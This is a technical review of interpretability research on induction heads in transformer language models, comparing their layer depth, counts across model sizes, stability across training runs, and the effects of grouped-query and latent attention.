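Most strong induction heads are in a model's middle layers. Xu names 20 of them in six models with 12 to 24 layers, and 17 are between 31% and 75% of the way through the model. In very small models, they are in or near the last layer. In OPT-66B, heads with high prefix-matching scores appear only from about halfway through.

Relative depth, a head's layer number divided by the model's number of layers, allows comparison between models of different sizes. Layer numbers here start at 1, so the last layer has a relative depth of 1. Head names still count from zero, so head 8.5 of a 12-layer model is in the ninth layer, at a relative depth of 0.75.

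### The previous-token constraint

An induction head can't be in the first layer because it needs the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The same is true of GPT-2's second mechanism, which also relies on a head in an earlier layer.

A previous-token head needs only position information to find its target, so it can form in the first layer. In the three largest models that Xu tested, most previous-token heads are in the first four layers. Induction heads depend on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so they could begin in the second layer, but they usually appear much later.

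Xu found one head with extreme previous-token selectivity in each of three smaller models: 27,776× in a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, 81,792× in Pythia 160M, and 23,634× in Pythia 410M. The table compares the position of the strongest previous-token head with the positions of the induction heads in each of the six models.

| Model | Layers | Strongest previous-token head | Induction heads |
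|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 124M | 12 | 6.9 | 7.4, 8.5, 8.6, 8.8, 8.10 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 3.2 | 5.0, 8.2 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 5.2 | 7.1, 8.6, 11.14 and eight others |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 3.5 | 4.4, 7.0, 7.1 |
| OLMo 1B | 16 | 11.10 | 2.11, 4.12, 12.8 |
| OLMoE | 16 | 8.10 | 5.10, 7.0, 9.8, 12.14 |

In the first four models, every induction head that Xu names comes after the strongest previous-token head. This order isn't necessary, however. In OLMo 1B, induction heads 2.11 and 4.12 come long before the strongest previous-token head, 11.10, and removing only 2.11 and 4.12 eliminated nearly all of the model's accuracy on the induction test. These two heads presumably rely on weaker previous-token heads in the first two layers, such as 0.5 (654×) and 1.2 (486×).

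Xu suggests that a model may concentrate this job in a single near-perfect head. Pythia 1B doesn't fit this pattern because two of its heads, 3.5 and 6.3, have a selectivity above one million.

In four of the six models, an induction head lies in the layer immediately after the strongest previous-token head. In Pythia 1B, the second-strongest previous-token head, 6.3, is also in the layer immediately before two induction heads. Heads in adjacent layers may therefore work together, as heads 13.4 and 14.3 of Qwen2.5 1.5B seemed to in the experiments by Saanum and colleagues. But some of these matches could be due to chance, because each model has induction heads in several layers. Xu also removed the larger models' previous-token heads only as a group, so the experiment doesn't show which induction head depends on which previous-token head.

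### Anthropic's 2022 sweep

Olsson and colleagues compared layers across the widest range of depths, using four families of models:

- small attention-only models with one to six layers
- small models of the same depths that also have MLPs
- six "full-scale" models, from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion
- one- and two-layer "smeared key" models, whose keys blend the current and previous tokens, with ordinary models as controls

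In the attention-only models, induction heads formed in the last layer. In the five- and six-layer models with MLPs, they formed more often in the second-to-last layer, at relative depths of 0.80 and 0.83. In the full-scale models, they formed at smaller relative depths, and in those with 24 and 40 layers, most were in the first half of the network.

One possible reason for the shift is that later layers in a deeper model can use the output of its induction heads. Olsson and colleagues guess that this happens with the head that helps to translate between English, French and German, because it attends to the right word but doesn't always raise that word's logit directly. An induction head in the last layer has no later layers to process its output.

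Abstract matching doesn't seem to require a late layer. The translation head is in layer 7 of the 40-layer model, while a head that mainly copies literal text is in layer 21. A third head recognises which kind of word pair a line contains, such as a month and an animal, but it isn't clear evidence either way because the paper lists it in layer 8 in a table and layer 26 in the text.

The sweep shows only roughly how induction heads are distributed across layers, because Olsson and colleagues state no cut-off for the layer comparison and give no count per layer. Their plots highlight only 100 of the 1,152 heads in the 24-layer model and 100 of the 1,600 in the 40-layer model. The "majority" of induction heads in the first half of the layers could be 55% or 95%, and their average depth could vary a good deal as a result.

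### Surveys of public models

Yin and Steinhardt located the top 2% of heads in each of the 12 models they studied. They generally found induction heads in "early-middle" layers and function-vector heads slightly deeper. They suggest that function-vector heads may sit deeper because they perform more abstract computation, but call this speculative.

The difference in depth between the two kinds of head is weak within individual models. Yin and Steinhardt's statistical tests give p-values of about 0.05 or less only for GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M. In GPT-2 large and Llama 2 7B, the induction heads are slightly deeper on average. Pythia 70M can't be tested, because 2% of its 48 heads is only one head of each kind.

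Still, induction heads come first in nine of the 11 models with a test result. If a coin toss decided the order in each model, this would happen in nine or more of them about 3% of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, since models in the same family share a design and training data. The result supports a general tendency but is too weak to identify a head's type from its layer.

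*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares induction heads with human memory. When people recall a list of words in any order, remembering one word tends to bring back words that were near it in the list, especially those that came after it. The contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model is an established mathematical account of this pattern. Induction heads share this bias towards what came next.

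To compare the two, Ji-An and colleagues showed each model 100 common English tokens in random order, then repeated the sequence. They measured how strongly each head attended to the earlier copy of the current token and to the five tokens on either side of it. They then fitted the CMR model to each head's attention scores and used the remaining error as the head's "CMR distance". They counted heads with a distance below 0.5 as CMR-like.

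CMR-like heads were often in the intermediate-to-late layers of GPT-2 small, eight Pythia models, Qwen-7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. A stricter cut-off of 0.1 gave a similar result in GPT-2 small and the Pythia models.

CMR distance selects a different and broader group of heads than Yin and Steinhardt do, so the later placement here may not contradict theirs. Heads that match prefixes and copy tend to have small CMR distances, but so do some heads that attend mainly to the earlier copy of the token itself, which aren't induction heads. The measure also uses attention scores from before the softmax, so a head can have the right pattern around the earlier copy even if it puts most of its attention on the first token of the text. In GPT-2 small, the head with the highest ordinary induction score in this study is head 5.1, halfway through the model, while CMR-like heads make up most of the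 heads in the intermediate-to-late layers.

### Relative depth compared

The table lists the results from the shallowest models to the deepest. Where a survey gives only a description, the table quotes or summarises it.

| Study | Model | Layers | Heads included | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Small, attention-only | 2–6 | High prefix-matching scores | 1.0 |
| Olsson and colleagues | Small, with MLPs | 5 and 6 | High prefix-matching scores | Mostly 0.80 and 0.83 |
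| Several papers | GPT-2 small | 12 | Five named heads | 0.50–0.67 |
| Xu | GPT-2-style, 124M | 12 | 50× | 0.67–0.75 |
| Xu | Pythia 160M | 12 | Two heads labelled as induction | 0.50, 0.75 |
| Xu | Pythia 1B | 16 | 50× | 0.31, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Xu | OLMo 1B | 16 | 50× | 0.19, 0.31, 0.81 |
| Xu | OLMoE | 16 | 50× | 0.38, 0.50, 0.63, 0.81 |
| Xu | Pythia 410M | 24 | Three named heads out of 11 | 0.33, 0.38, 0.50 |
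| Olsson and colleagues | Full-scale | 24 and 40 | High prefix-matching scores | Majority below 0.5 |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 12 models | 6–48 | Top 2% | "Early-middle" |
| Ji-An and colleagues | 12 models | 6–36 | CMR distance below 0.5 | "Intermediate-to-late" |
| Bansal and colleagues | OPT-66B | 64 | High prefix-matching scores | 0.48 and above |

As models get deeper, the layer number of their induction heads tends to rise slowly, while their relative depth (layer number divided by total layers) falls. The six-layer model with MLPs has most of its induction heads in the fifth layer. The 12-layer models have theirs in the sixth to ninth layers, and the three named heads in Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, are in the eighth to twelfth. At the same relative depth as in the 12-layer models, they would be in layers 12 to 18. A deeper model seems to need only a few more layers before its induction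 heads, and most of the additional layers come after them.

OLMo 1B and OLMoE each have an induction head in the thirteenth of 16 layers, so they fit this trend less well. OPT-66B doesn't fit it at all, because it is the deepest model in the table and its high-scoring heads start in layer 31.

### Why OPT-66B differs

Part of the disagreement is about wording. Bansal and colleagues call layers 31 and above the "upper layers" of OPT-66B, but layer 31 of 64 is just before the middle. Ji-An and colleagues cite the same survey as evidence that induction heads are mostly in intermediate layers. If most of OPT-66B's high-scoring heads were in layers 31 to 40, their relative depth would be 0.48 to 0.63, similar to that of the induction heads in GPT-2 small.

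Most induction heads in Anthropic's 24- and 40-layer models are in the first half of the layers, while OPT-66B has almost none in its first half. Both surveys used the same kind of test, so the test is unlikely to explain the difference.

When a model has few induction heads, the counting rule can greatly change their average depth. At 100×, OLMo 1B has two, with an average relative depth of 0.25. Lowering the cut-off to 50× adds head 12.8 and raises the average to 0.44. Requiring heads to copy would also change the result for OPT-66B, because most of its high copying scores are in layers 41 and above, at relative depths of at least 0.64. No heads in the first half of OPT-66B have high prefix-matching scores, though a lenient rule might count some moderate scorers there.

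A layer's average score can also hide a strong induction head among many weak ones. Suppose one layer of OPT-66B had a single head with a score of 0.90 and 71 heads with 0.01, while another had 72 heads with 0.05. The first layer's average would be 0.02 and the second's 0.05, although only the first has a strong induction head. This could affect results that summarise whole layers, such as Ji-An and colleagues' percentages of CMR-like heads. It can't explain the OPT-66B result, because the heatmap shows each head separately.

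Differences in training are a more plausible explanation. Bansal and colleagues suggest that large language models may be undertrained for in-context learning, meaning the use of examples or other information in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads in the Pythia models start out as induction heads and later lose much of their induction score. Function-vector heads tend to be slightly deeper than induction heads, so as these heads change, the remaining induction heads should be earlier on average. A model that stopped training sooner might keep more of its late induction heads. This would help explain why OPT-66B's induction heads are later, but the effect is probably too small to be the full explanation, since the two kinds of head differ only slightly in depth.

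The way a model represents position may also affect which layers hold its induction heads. OPT and GPT-2 add position information to the residual stream, which GPT-2's second induction mechanism requires. Olsson and colleagues note that their models don't do this and so can't use that mechanism. Lieberum's candidate heads were mostly from the middle layers onward in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which also adds position information this way. However, Yin and Steinhardt's "early-middle" description covers four GPT-2 models, and *Interpretability in the Wild* found no significant sign of the second mechanism in GPT-2 small's heads 5.5 and 6.9.

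The surveys can't separate the effects of training from those of design, because each of Anthropic's models comes from one training run and OPT-66B differs from them in size, data and architecture. Comparing models of the same shape would be more informative. Anthropic's small and full-scale families each include a six-layer model with MLPs, the same width and 12 heads per layer, but the two were trained differently. Olsson and colleagues describe the full-scale family only as a whole, so it's unclear from their description how much of the shift towards earlier layers appears between these two models.

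### How stable the layers are across training runs

Xu trained six copies of the eight-layer, 51-million-parameter model that recalls code words, each with a different random seed. Each example of the retrieval task contained "The secret code is" followed by a code word, then some filler, then "What is the secret code?"

Xu picked out four to six heads in each version by how varied their outputs became during training. In one version, all four heads were in the first layer. In the other five, the heads were all in the last three layers, in different combinations. All six versions learned the task.

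The retrieval task differs from the standard induction test. The code word first appears after "is", but the model has to produce it after a question mark, so a head that looked for an earlier copy of the current token and read the next one would not find the answer. The code words also come from a fixed list of 512 that the model sees throughout training, so a first-layer head can learn to recognise them directly and perform the task. The previous-token constraint rules out ordinary induction in the first layer. Xu used this task because the model was too small for the usual induction test to give useful results.

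The difference between versions may also be smaller than it looks. Xu took the heads selected in each of two versions and removed each set from both versions.

| Heads removed | Accuracy, first-layer version | Accuracy, late-layer version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 52.6% |
| The four first-layer heads | 15.1% | 25.1% |
| The four heads in the last two layers | 83.8% | 27.3% |
| Random heads in the last two layers | 84.4% | 51.8% |

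The first-layer version barely uses its last two layers for this task, since removing all 32 heads there lowered its accuracy only to 82.6%. The late-layer version lost about as much accuracy without the four first-layer heads as without its own selected heads. Xu concludes that both versions use the same first-layer heads and that the late-layer version also uses later ones. But the control for the late-layer version removed random heads from the last two layers, not from the first layer. Removing any four first-layer heads might have lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so the result doesn't show that those particular heads retrieve the code word in both versions.

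The exact positions of ordinary induction heads seem to change more between runs than their approximate depth does. No position recurred in all three of Fittschen and colleagues' runs, and GPT-2 small and Xu's 124-million-parameter model share no induction head positions. All 12 named induction heads in those two models and Pythia 160M, which has the same layout, are between the sixth and ninth layers.

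Induction heads can stay in place when the training data changes. Xu continued training the 124-million-parameter model on a second collection of English web text, and the same five heads passed the 50× cut-off before and after. The second phase used only about half a billion tokens, and the two collections were similar, so a longer run on computer code or another language could still move the heads.

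## How the number of induction heads changes with model size

Larger models probably have more induction heads, but the published counts are too few and too mixed to show how fast the number grows. Researchers have variously proposed that a small, fixed number of heads performs a given task at every model size, that specialised heads make up a constant share of all heads, and that larger models use more heads for each task.

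These proposals concern different quantities. The number of induction heads can rise while their share of all heads falls, and the strongest ones can become either stronger or weaker. At Xu's 50× cut-off, for example, Pythia 410M has 11 induction heads, and a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters has five. But Pythia 410M has a slightly lower share (2.9% against 3.5%), and its strongest induction head is weaker (203× against 681×). By the probable formula, the strongest head puts about 44% of its attention on the target in Pythia 410M and about 73% in the GPT-2-style model.

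### Why a plot against parameters misleads

As parameters increase, Xu's counts of induction heads rise from five to 11, then fall to three or four at a billion parameters. Much of that fall disappears when the counts are divided by the total number of heads, because Pythia 1B has only a third as many heads as Pythia 410M.

Even in a model family that scales regularly, the number of heads grows more slowly than the number of parameters. The table shows the six "full-scale" models that Olsson and colleagues scored.

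| Layers | Parameters | Heads per layer | Total heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13M | 8 | 32 |
| 6 | 42M | 12 | 72 |
| 10 | 200M | 20 | 200 |
| 16 | 810M | 32 | 512 |
| 24 | 2.7B | 48 | 1,152 |
| 40 | 13B | 40 | 1,600 |

For a model with L layers, vectors of length d and heads of width w, leaving out the embeddings:

- parameters ≈ 12 · L · d²
- heads = L · d / w

In this family, the model width d is always 128 times the number of layers L, and the head width w is 64 in all but the largest model. Parameters therefore grow with the cube of L and heads with its square, so a model with ten times the parameters has only about 4.6 times as many heads. The 40-layer model's heads are twice as wide, so it has only 1.4 times as many heads as the 24-layer model despite having almost five times the parameters. Even if induction heads made up exactly 3% of the heads in every model, their number would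 grow more slowly than the parameter count.

The totals also include some local heads, which can attend only to tokens within a fixed distance and so can't copy from further back. The share of induction heads would therefore be higher than in the table if only heads that can attend to the whole text were counted.

### Xu's five models

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* gives the most direct comparison of counts, listing the number of induction heads in each of five models. Xu calls the set of induction heads in a model its induction circuit.

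| Model | Training text | Total heads | Induction heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 124M | FineWeb | 144 | 3–6 | 2.1–4.2% |
| Pythia 410M | The Pile | 384 | 11 | 2.9% |
| Pythia 1B | The Pile | 128 | 3 | 2.3% |
| OLMo 1B | DCLM | 256 | 3 | 1.2% |
| OLMoE | DCLM | 256 | 4 | 1.6% |

Xu says the range for the smallest model depends on the threshold. But six is also the number of heads Xu removed from this model in an ablation, and three of those were previous-token heads. The count of five at 50× is the one to compare with the other rows.

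Xu concludes from these figures that circuit size is "sublinear" in the number of heads, meaning it grows less than proportionally. The data are too weak to support this. If circuit size grows as the total number of heads raised to a power p, then p = 0 means the size is fixed and p = 1 means the circuit is a constant share of all heads. Fitting p to the five models gives about 0.7, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.0 to 2.4, which includes both values. Without Pythia 410M, the estimate drops to about −0.1, so the upward trend depends on one model.

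In the two Pythia models, by contrast, the number of induction heads grows slightly faster than the total number of heads. Pythia 410M has three times as many heads as Pythia 1B and 3.7 times as many induction heads.

The five models also differ in more than size. The two with the lowest shares, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, come from the same developer and learned from similar text. Training texts also vary in how repetitive they are. Aoyama and colleagues measured how often, when a token reappeared in a passage, the next token was one that had followed it before. In passages of 1,024 tokens, this happened about 54% of the time in the Pile and 29% in FineWeb. In their experiments, models trained on passages with more repeated pairs formed stronger induction heads. Xu's data also include only one training run for each of the five models, so they don't show how much the count varies by chance.

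Pythia 160M would have been a useful addition because it shares its training text with two of the five models. Xu labelled two of its heads as induction heads, and removing both reduced accuracy on the induction test from 4.7% to 0.05%. But Xu gave each head only one label in this case, so a count at the 50× threshold could be higher.

### More heads or weaker heads

Xu's work on Pythia 410M led to the idea that larger models spread induction over more heads. In an early attempt to disable induction, Xu removed six heads, which lowered accuracy on the test by 43%. In a second attempt, Xu removed three heads chosen by their attention patterns, which lowered it by 77%. Xu considered two explanations for the remaining accuracy: either each induction head was weaker than in the smaller model ("dilution"), or induction was spread over more heads ("distribution"). Removing all 11 heads at 50× or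 above then brought accuracy to zero, and Xu concluded that distribution was right and that the total amount of induction was preserved.

The two explanations are compatible, and the figures fit both, since Pythia 410M has more induction heads than the GPT-2-style model and its best one is weaker. Zero accuracy after ablation shows that Xu had found enough heads to disable the task, but not that their combined strength equals that of the heads in another model. Testing that would require the sum of the heads' scores in each model, which Xu doesn't report. The pattern also doesn't continue in Pythia 1B, where the strongest head is even weaker (182×) but only three heads reach 50×.

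Olsson and colleagues' plots, which cover a wider range of model sizes, provide some evidence that scores separate more sharply in small models than in full-scale ones. When most heads score near zero and a few near one, almost any cut-off between the two groups gives the same count. As more heads score in between, the count depends more on the cut-off. Induction heads are therefore harder to count in larger models, even with a perfect test.

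It is less clear whether the share of heads with intermediate scores grows. Olsson and colleagues give no measure of sharpness, and their small models have at most 72 heads, while the largest full-scale model has 1,600. A plot with more heads would show more intermediate scores even if their share were the same.

The strongest heads don't seem to weaken with model size on repeated random tokens. Olsson and colleagues report prefix-matching scores of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94 for three heads in their 40-layer model, and the best head in Llama 3 8B scores 0.98. The fall from 681× to 203× in Xu's models may therefore come from the training text or from the single-pair test, which suits heads that need only one matching token. If so, larger models have more moderate heads but still have strong ones.

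Some of the additional heads may not be induction heads. Olsson and colleagues found that their models with more than 16 layers contain a few heads that match prefixes but have negative copying scores. Counting heads by attention alone would therefore exaggerate the growth in induction heads across this model family.

Models with more induction heads also don't gain more from context, at least by Olsson and colleagues' main measure, which compares a model's loss (prediction error) at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. After induction heads form, the loss is about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss) lower at the 500th token than at the 50th, whether the model has two layers or 13 billion parameters. The additional heads may still help, because large models already predict the 50th token better, and improving on that by 0.4 nats may be harder.

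### Task circuits in the Pythia family

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied only the Pythia family, whose models were all trained on the same data with the same batch size, so neither can explain differences between the models. They traced circuits in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured task performance in models of up to 12 billion. Pythia's developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model during training.

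They used four simple tasks:

- naming the right person in sentences like the one about Mary and John
- choosing a pronoun that matches a name
- choosing an end year for a war that is later than its start year
- making a verb agree with its subject

For each task and saved version of the model, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of attention heads and MLPs, with the connections between them) that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they corrupted the rest of the model.

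The kinds of head in these circuits were similar across sizes. In the task about names, the circuits largely matched the one known from GPT-2 small, except that copy-suppression heads helped by lowering the logit of the wrong name. Tigges and colleagues found that each step's dependence on the expected heads was generally above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Unlike the larger models' circuits, however, the one in Pythia 160M used no heads that detect repeated tokens.

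During training, the individual heads changed much more than the overall method. In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, head 5.9 lost its ability to make the next item in a series more likely, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", just as head 11.0 gained it. Accuracy on the tasks stayed steady because other heads took over. Circuits in larger models usually kept more of their components from one checkpoint to the next.

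Nearly all surveys of induction heads score a model only once, at the end of training. If induction heads change roles in the same way, the count from one saved version depends partly on when in training it was saved.

Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of components in a circuit was 0.72 for two of the tasks, 0.9 for the task about years and 0.6 for the one about pronouns. Tigges and colleagues call this a "diffusion" of roles, in which more heads do the same job instead of each head becoming more specialised.

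The correlations are suggestive, but they come from only six models. With that few, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one of the four does. The component counts also combine heads of every type with MLPs, so they don't show whether the number of induction heads grew. They don't show a growing share of components either, because most of the larger models have more components in total.

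Tigges and colleagues measured induction scores only for heads inside the task circuits, then rescaled each model's scores to show how they changed during training. The resulting curves show that induction appears soon after 2 billion tokens in most model sizes, but they don't show how many heads perform it.

### Model size and the start of induction

Aoyama and colleagues found no sign that larger models form their first induction head sooner, even though larger models have more heads that could become one. They studied 35 models, from a two-layer model with 16 heads to Pythia 6.9B with 1,024.

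They followed the highest prefix-matching score in each model during training. The score typically stays near zero, climbs quickly and then levels off. They fitted three straight segments to this curve and used the first bend as the point where induction heads emerge. They then tested whether batch size, context size or model size could predict it. Batch size (B) is the number of sequences in each training update, and context size (C) is the number of tokens in each sequence. The best formula left out model size:

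- updates before emergence ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates needed before induction heads appear by about 23%. But each update contains twice as many tokens, so the model sees about 55% more text by that point.

When Aoyama and colleagues included model size in their fit, its exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. By that estimate, a tenfold increase in model size would change the number of updates by less than 1%, but the interval allows anything from a 26% decrease to a 33% increase. Between the smallest model and Pythia 6.9B, which has about 138 times as many parameters, the number of updates could nearly halve or nearly double. The study therefore rules out a strong effect of size but not a moderate one. Its only models above 350 million parameters are from the Pythia family.

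For Pythia's batch and context sizes, the formula predicts the first rise at about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues report a later point, soon after 2 billion tokens. The two results are compatible because Aoyama and colleagues mark the start of the rise, and Pythia's developers saved no versions of the models between 512 and 1,000 updates. Olsson and colleagues also saw induction heads form in a narrow early window at every model size. But they saved their full-scale models only each time the number of updates doubled, so they could have missed a twofold difference in timing between sizes.

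Two models can produce their first strong induction head at the same time and still end up with different numbers of them, such as five and fifty. Aoyama and colleagues tracked only the best head, so their results don't show how many each model ends up with.

Their results do suggest that differences in training can distort comparisons between model sizes. After a billion tokens, the best induction heads were weaker in models trained with larger batches, possibly because those models had received fewer updates. In Anthropic's full-scale family, the 24- and 40-layer models switched to larger updates partway through training, so some of the difference in their scores could come from the training schedule instead of size.

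### How one set of scores can support all three accounts

Depending on the cut-off, the same scores can give a fixed number of induction heads as models grow, a constant share of all heads, or a growing number of weak heads. The table counts the heads above three cut-offs in two invented models, one with 100 heads and one with 1,000.

| Minimum score | Heads in small model | Heads in large model | Apparent result |
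|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 (2%) | 3 (0.3%) | A fixed circuit |
| 0.3 | 3 (3%) | 30 (3%) | A constant share |
| 0.1 | 5 (5%) | 150 (15%) | A growing set of weak heads |

A researcher who used only one of these cut-offs would have no reason to doubt the result.

Real results follow the same pattern. Xu's fixed circuit comes from a fairly strict cut-off of 50×, which few heads pass in any of the five models. The idea of diffusion comes from an inclusive rule that the circuit must preserve 80% of a model's performance, so the circuit can include many components with small effects.

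The claim that induction heads make up a constant share of all heads across model sizes has the weakest support. Xu's figure of 17–19% covers specialised heads of every kind, and only one of the 65 specialised heads in Pythia 410M was labelled an induction head. In Pythia 160M and 410M, about 18% of heads score above the induction noise floor. Xu treats this similar share as independent confirmation, but the two figures count different things and could match by coincidence.

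Xu limits the claim of a constant share above the noise floor to models of the same family and similar scale, because the share varies widely among the three larger models. One of them, Pythia 1B, is in the same family as the other two Pythia models but has a share of 26%, so only two models support the claim.

### A comparison that could decide between them

A better test would be to score every head in one model family with the same probe, then count the induction heads at several cut-offs. The Pythia models suit this test because they share their training data and batch size. Pythia 160M has 144 heads and Pythia 6.9B has 1,024, about seven times as many, so the accounts make different predictions.

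| Account | Change at a high cut-off | Change at a low cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed circuit | About the same number | About the same number |
| Constant share | About seven times as many | About seven times as many |
| Growing set of weak heads | About the same number | More than seven times as many |

Comparing Pythia models can also separate the effect of parameter count from that of head count. Pythia 410M and 1.4B both have 384 heads in 24 layers, and Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B both have 1,024 heads in 32 layers. The number of induction heads should be similar within each pair if it depends on the total number of heads, and should differ if it depends on parameters. Pythia 1B offers another check because it has more parameters than Pythia 410M but only a third of the heads.

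Small counts will be noisy. When a model has three induction heads, one head crossing the cut-off changes the count by a third, so the comparison should include several checkpoints from late in each model's training and, where possible, several training runs. Summing all heads' scores, after subtracting the level expected by chance, requires no cut-off and would also test Xu's claim that larger models preserve the total amount of induction.

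Most of the measurements needed to compare counts across model sizes may already exist. Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads of seven Pythia models on the same repeated random tokens, but used the top 2% of heads in each model. Counting the heads that score above fixed cut-offs would be a quick first test.

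## How attention design and training change the pattern

Training can change how many strong induction heads a model has and which layers hold them. In a 36-layer model that researchers built by copying layers, the strongest induction heads appear every four layers. In another experiment, removing the reward for copying cut the number of very strong heads from 12 to one. The effects of attention design are less certain, because the studies compare models that also differ in other ways.

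### Grouped-query attention

In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own query, key and value matrices. While generating text, the model has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens for every head. Grouped-query attention (GQA) saves memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a KV head. With h query heads and n KV heads in a layer, each KV head serves r = h/n query heads, and the stored keys and values take up r times less memory. Counting heads from zero, with w for the width of a head:

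- output of query head i = softmax(Qᵢ · K_gᵀ / √w) · V_g, where g is i/r rounded down

In grouped-query attention, each query head still has its own attention pattern because its queries differ from those of the other heads in its group, so a survey can score every query head as usual. But the heads in a group share the same keys and values, which makes them less independent than ordinary heads.

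In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Sohan Venkatesh compares three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention (GQA). The test has 200 sequences of random tokens in which a pair [A][B] appears once and [A] appears again at the end. Venkatesh measured each head's attention from the second [A] to [B], and how well the model predicted [B] compared with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. He then ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its performance.

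| Model | Query heads per layer | KV heads per layer | Advantage over a uniform guess | Highest attention score | Heads removed for 80% damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 12 | −7.67 | 0.67 | over 20 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 16 | 16 | 5.85 | 0.88 | 22 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 5.57 | 0.77 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14 | 2 | 6.46 | 0.91 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.97 | 6 |
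| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4 | 6.28 | 0.87 | 6 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention design is a better predictor of how concentrated a circuit is than model size. The proposed reason is that many query heads share a few sets of values in GQA, which creates a bottleneck. The same contrast appeared in two other tasks. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, one ablation was enough in each Qwen2.5 model, while the Pythia models needed two to five.

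However, a "head" is a different unit in each of the two families. Venkatesh explains that ablating one KV head in these Qwen2.5 models silences all the query heads that share it, six or seven in total. For example, on the sentences about names, the five most important heads in Qwen2.5 1.5B are heads 6 to 10 of the first layer, which all share one KV head.

The next table converts the number of ablations into the number of query heads disabled, assuming that each removal in the induction test also disabled a whole group. The lower figure applies if all the removed heads were in one group, and the higher figure applies if each was in a different group.

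| Model | Total query heads | Query heads silenced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 22 | 5.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 28 | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | 7–14 | 2.1–4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | 6–36 | 1.8–10.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 7–42 | 0.9–5.4% |

By this count, the two families may not differ. The ablations show that GQA models have fewer parts to remove, which follows from the design, but they don't show that fewer query heads perform induction.

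The heatmaps of attention scores are better evidence because they show each query head separately. Venkatesh describes noticeably fewer high-scoring heads in Qwen2.5 7B than in Pythia 6.9B, and a cluster around layers 14 to 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. But the paper gives no count or cut-off for these heatmaps, and Pythia 6.9B has 240 more heads in total.

Even a clear difference in the heatmaps could have causes other than GQA. As Venkatesh acknowledges, the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and isolating its effect would require matched models trained with and without GQA.

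Other GQA models don't have unusually few induction heads. Llama 3 8B, for example, has about the same share as models with standard attention. GQA also doesn't confine induction heads to one part of the network. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* identifies four induction heads, 4.4, 15.0, 17.3 and 22.4, in Gemma 2 2B, another GQA model. They range from the fifth to the twenty-third of the model's 26 layers.

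### Why Pythia 160M scored below chance

On an average sequence, Pythia 160M gave the correct token about 1/2,100 of the probability that a uniform guess would. Venkatesh takes this to mean that the model has no working induction heads.

Other evidence contradicts this. Xu found two working induction heads in this model, and Chen and colleagues also studied induction heads in it. In Venkatesh's own heatmap, one head in layer 8 puts 0.67 of its attention on the target. This could be Xu's head 8.2.

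The probe's baseline is probably part of the problem. A language model concentrates probability on tokens that are plausible in context, so a random token usually gets much less than an equal share. An induction head could raise the probability of [B] a hundredfold and still leave it below an equal share. A better baseline would be the probability the same model gives [B] when a different token replaces the first [B]. The difference would measure how much the earlier pair raised the probability of [B].

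The figure of "over 20" heads for this model is also misleading. The model has no positive advantage to lose, so the damage can't reach 80%, however many induction heads it has. The comparison between families therefore depends on two Pythia models and three Qwen2.5 models.

### Latent attention and the heads in layer 12

Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model, saves memory by compressing the vector at each position into a much shorter one, then computing every head's keys and values from that. Information about position skips this compression and enters the keys separately.

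S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a 114-million-parameter model that uses multi-head latent attention (MLA) and has 24 layers of eight heads. The model compresses vectors of 512 numbers to 128, cutting the memory needed for keys and values by 81%. They trained it on web text, code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They classified all 192 heads and found five induction heads, all in layer 12.

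| Head | Induction score |
|---|---|
| 12.6 | 0.250 |
| 12.5 | 0.240 |
| 12.7 | 0.204 |
| 12.2 | 0.202 |
| 12.3 | 0.194 |

The five heads make up 2.6% of the total, a typical share. Their scores are low compared with those in other surveys, possibly because the test used 50 passages from the stories instead of repeated random tokens, and many words in a 64-token story have no earlier occurrence. S and colleagues state no cut-off but report that no other layer showed a comparable signal.

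They suggest that the bottleneck causes this clustering. An induction head needs keys that mark the right position and values that carry the right token, and in MLA both come from the same compressed vector, so it may be efficient for all the induction heads to use a single layer's compressed vectors.

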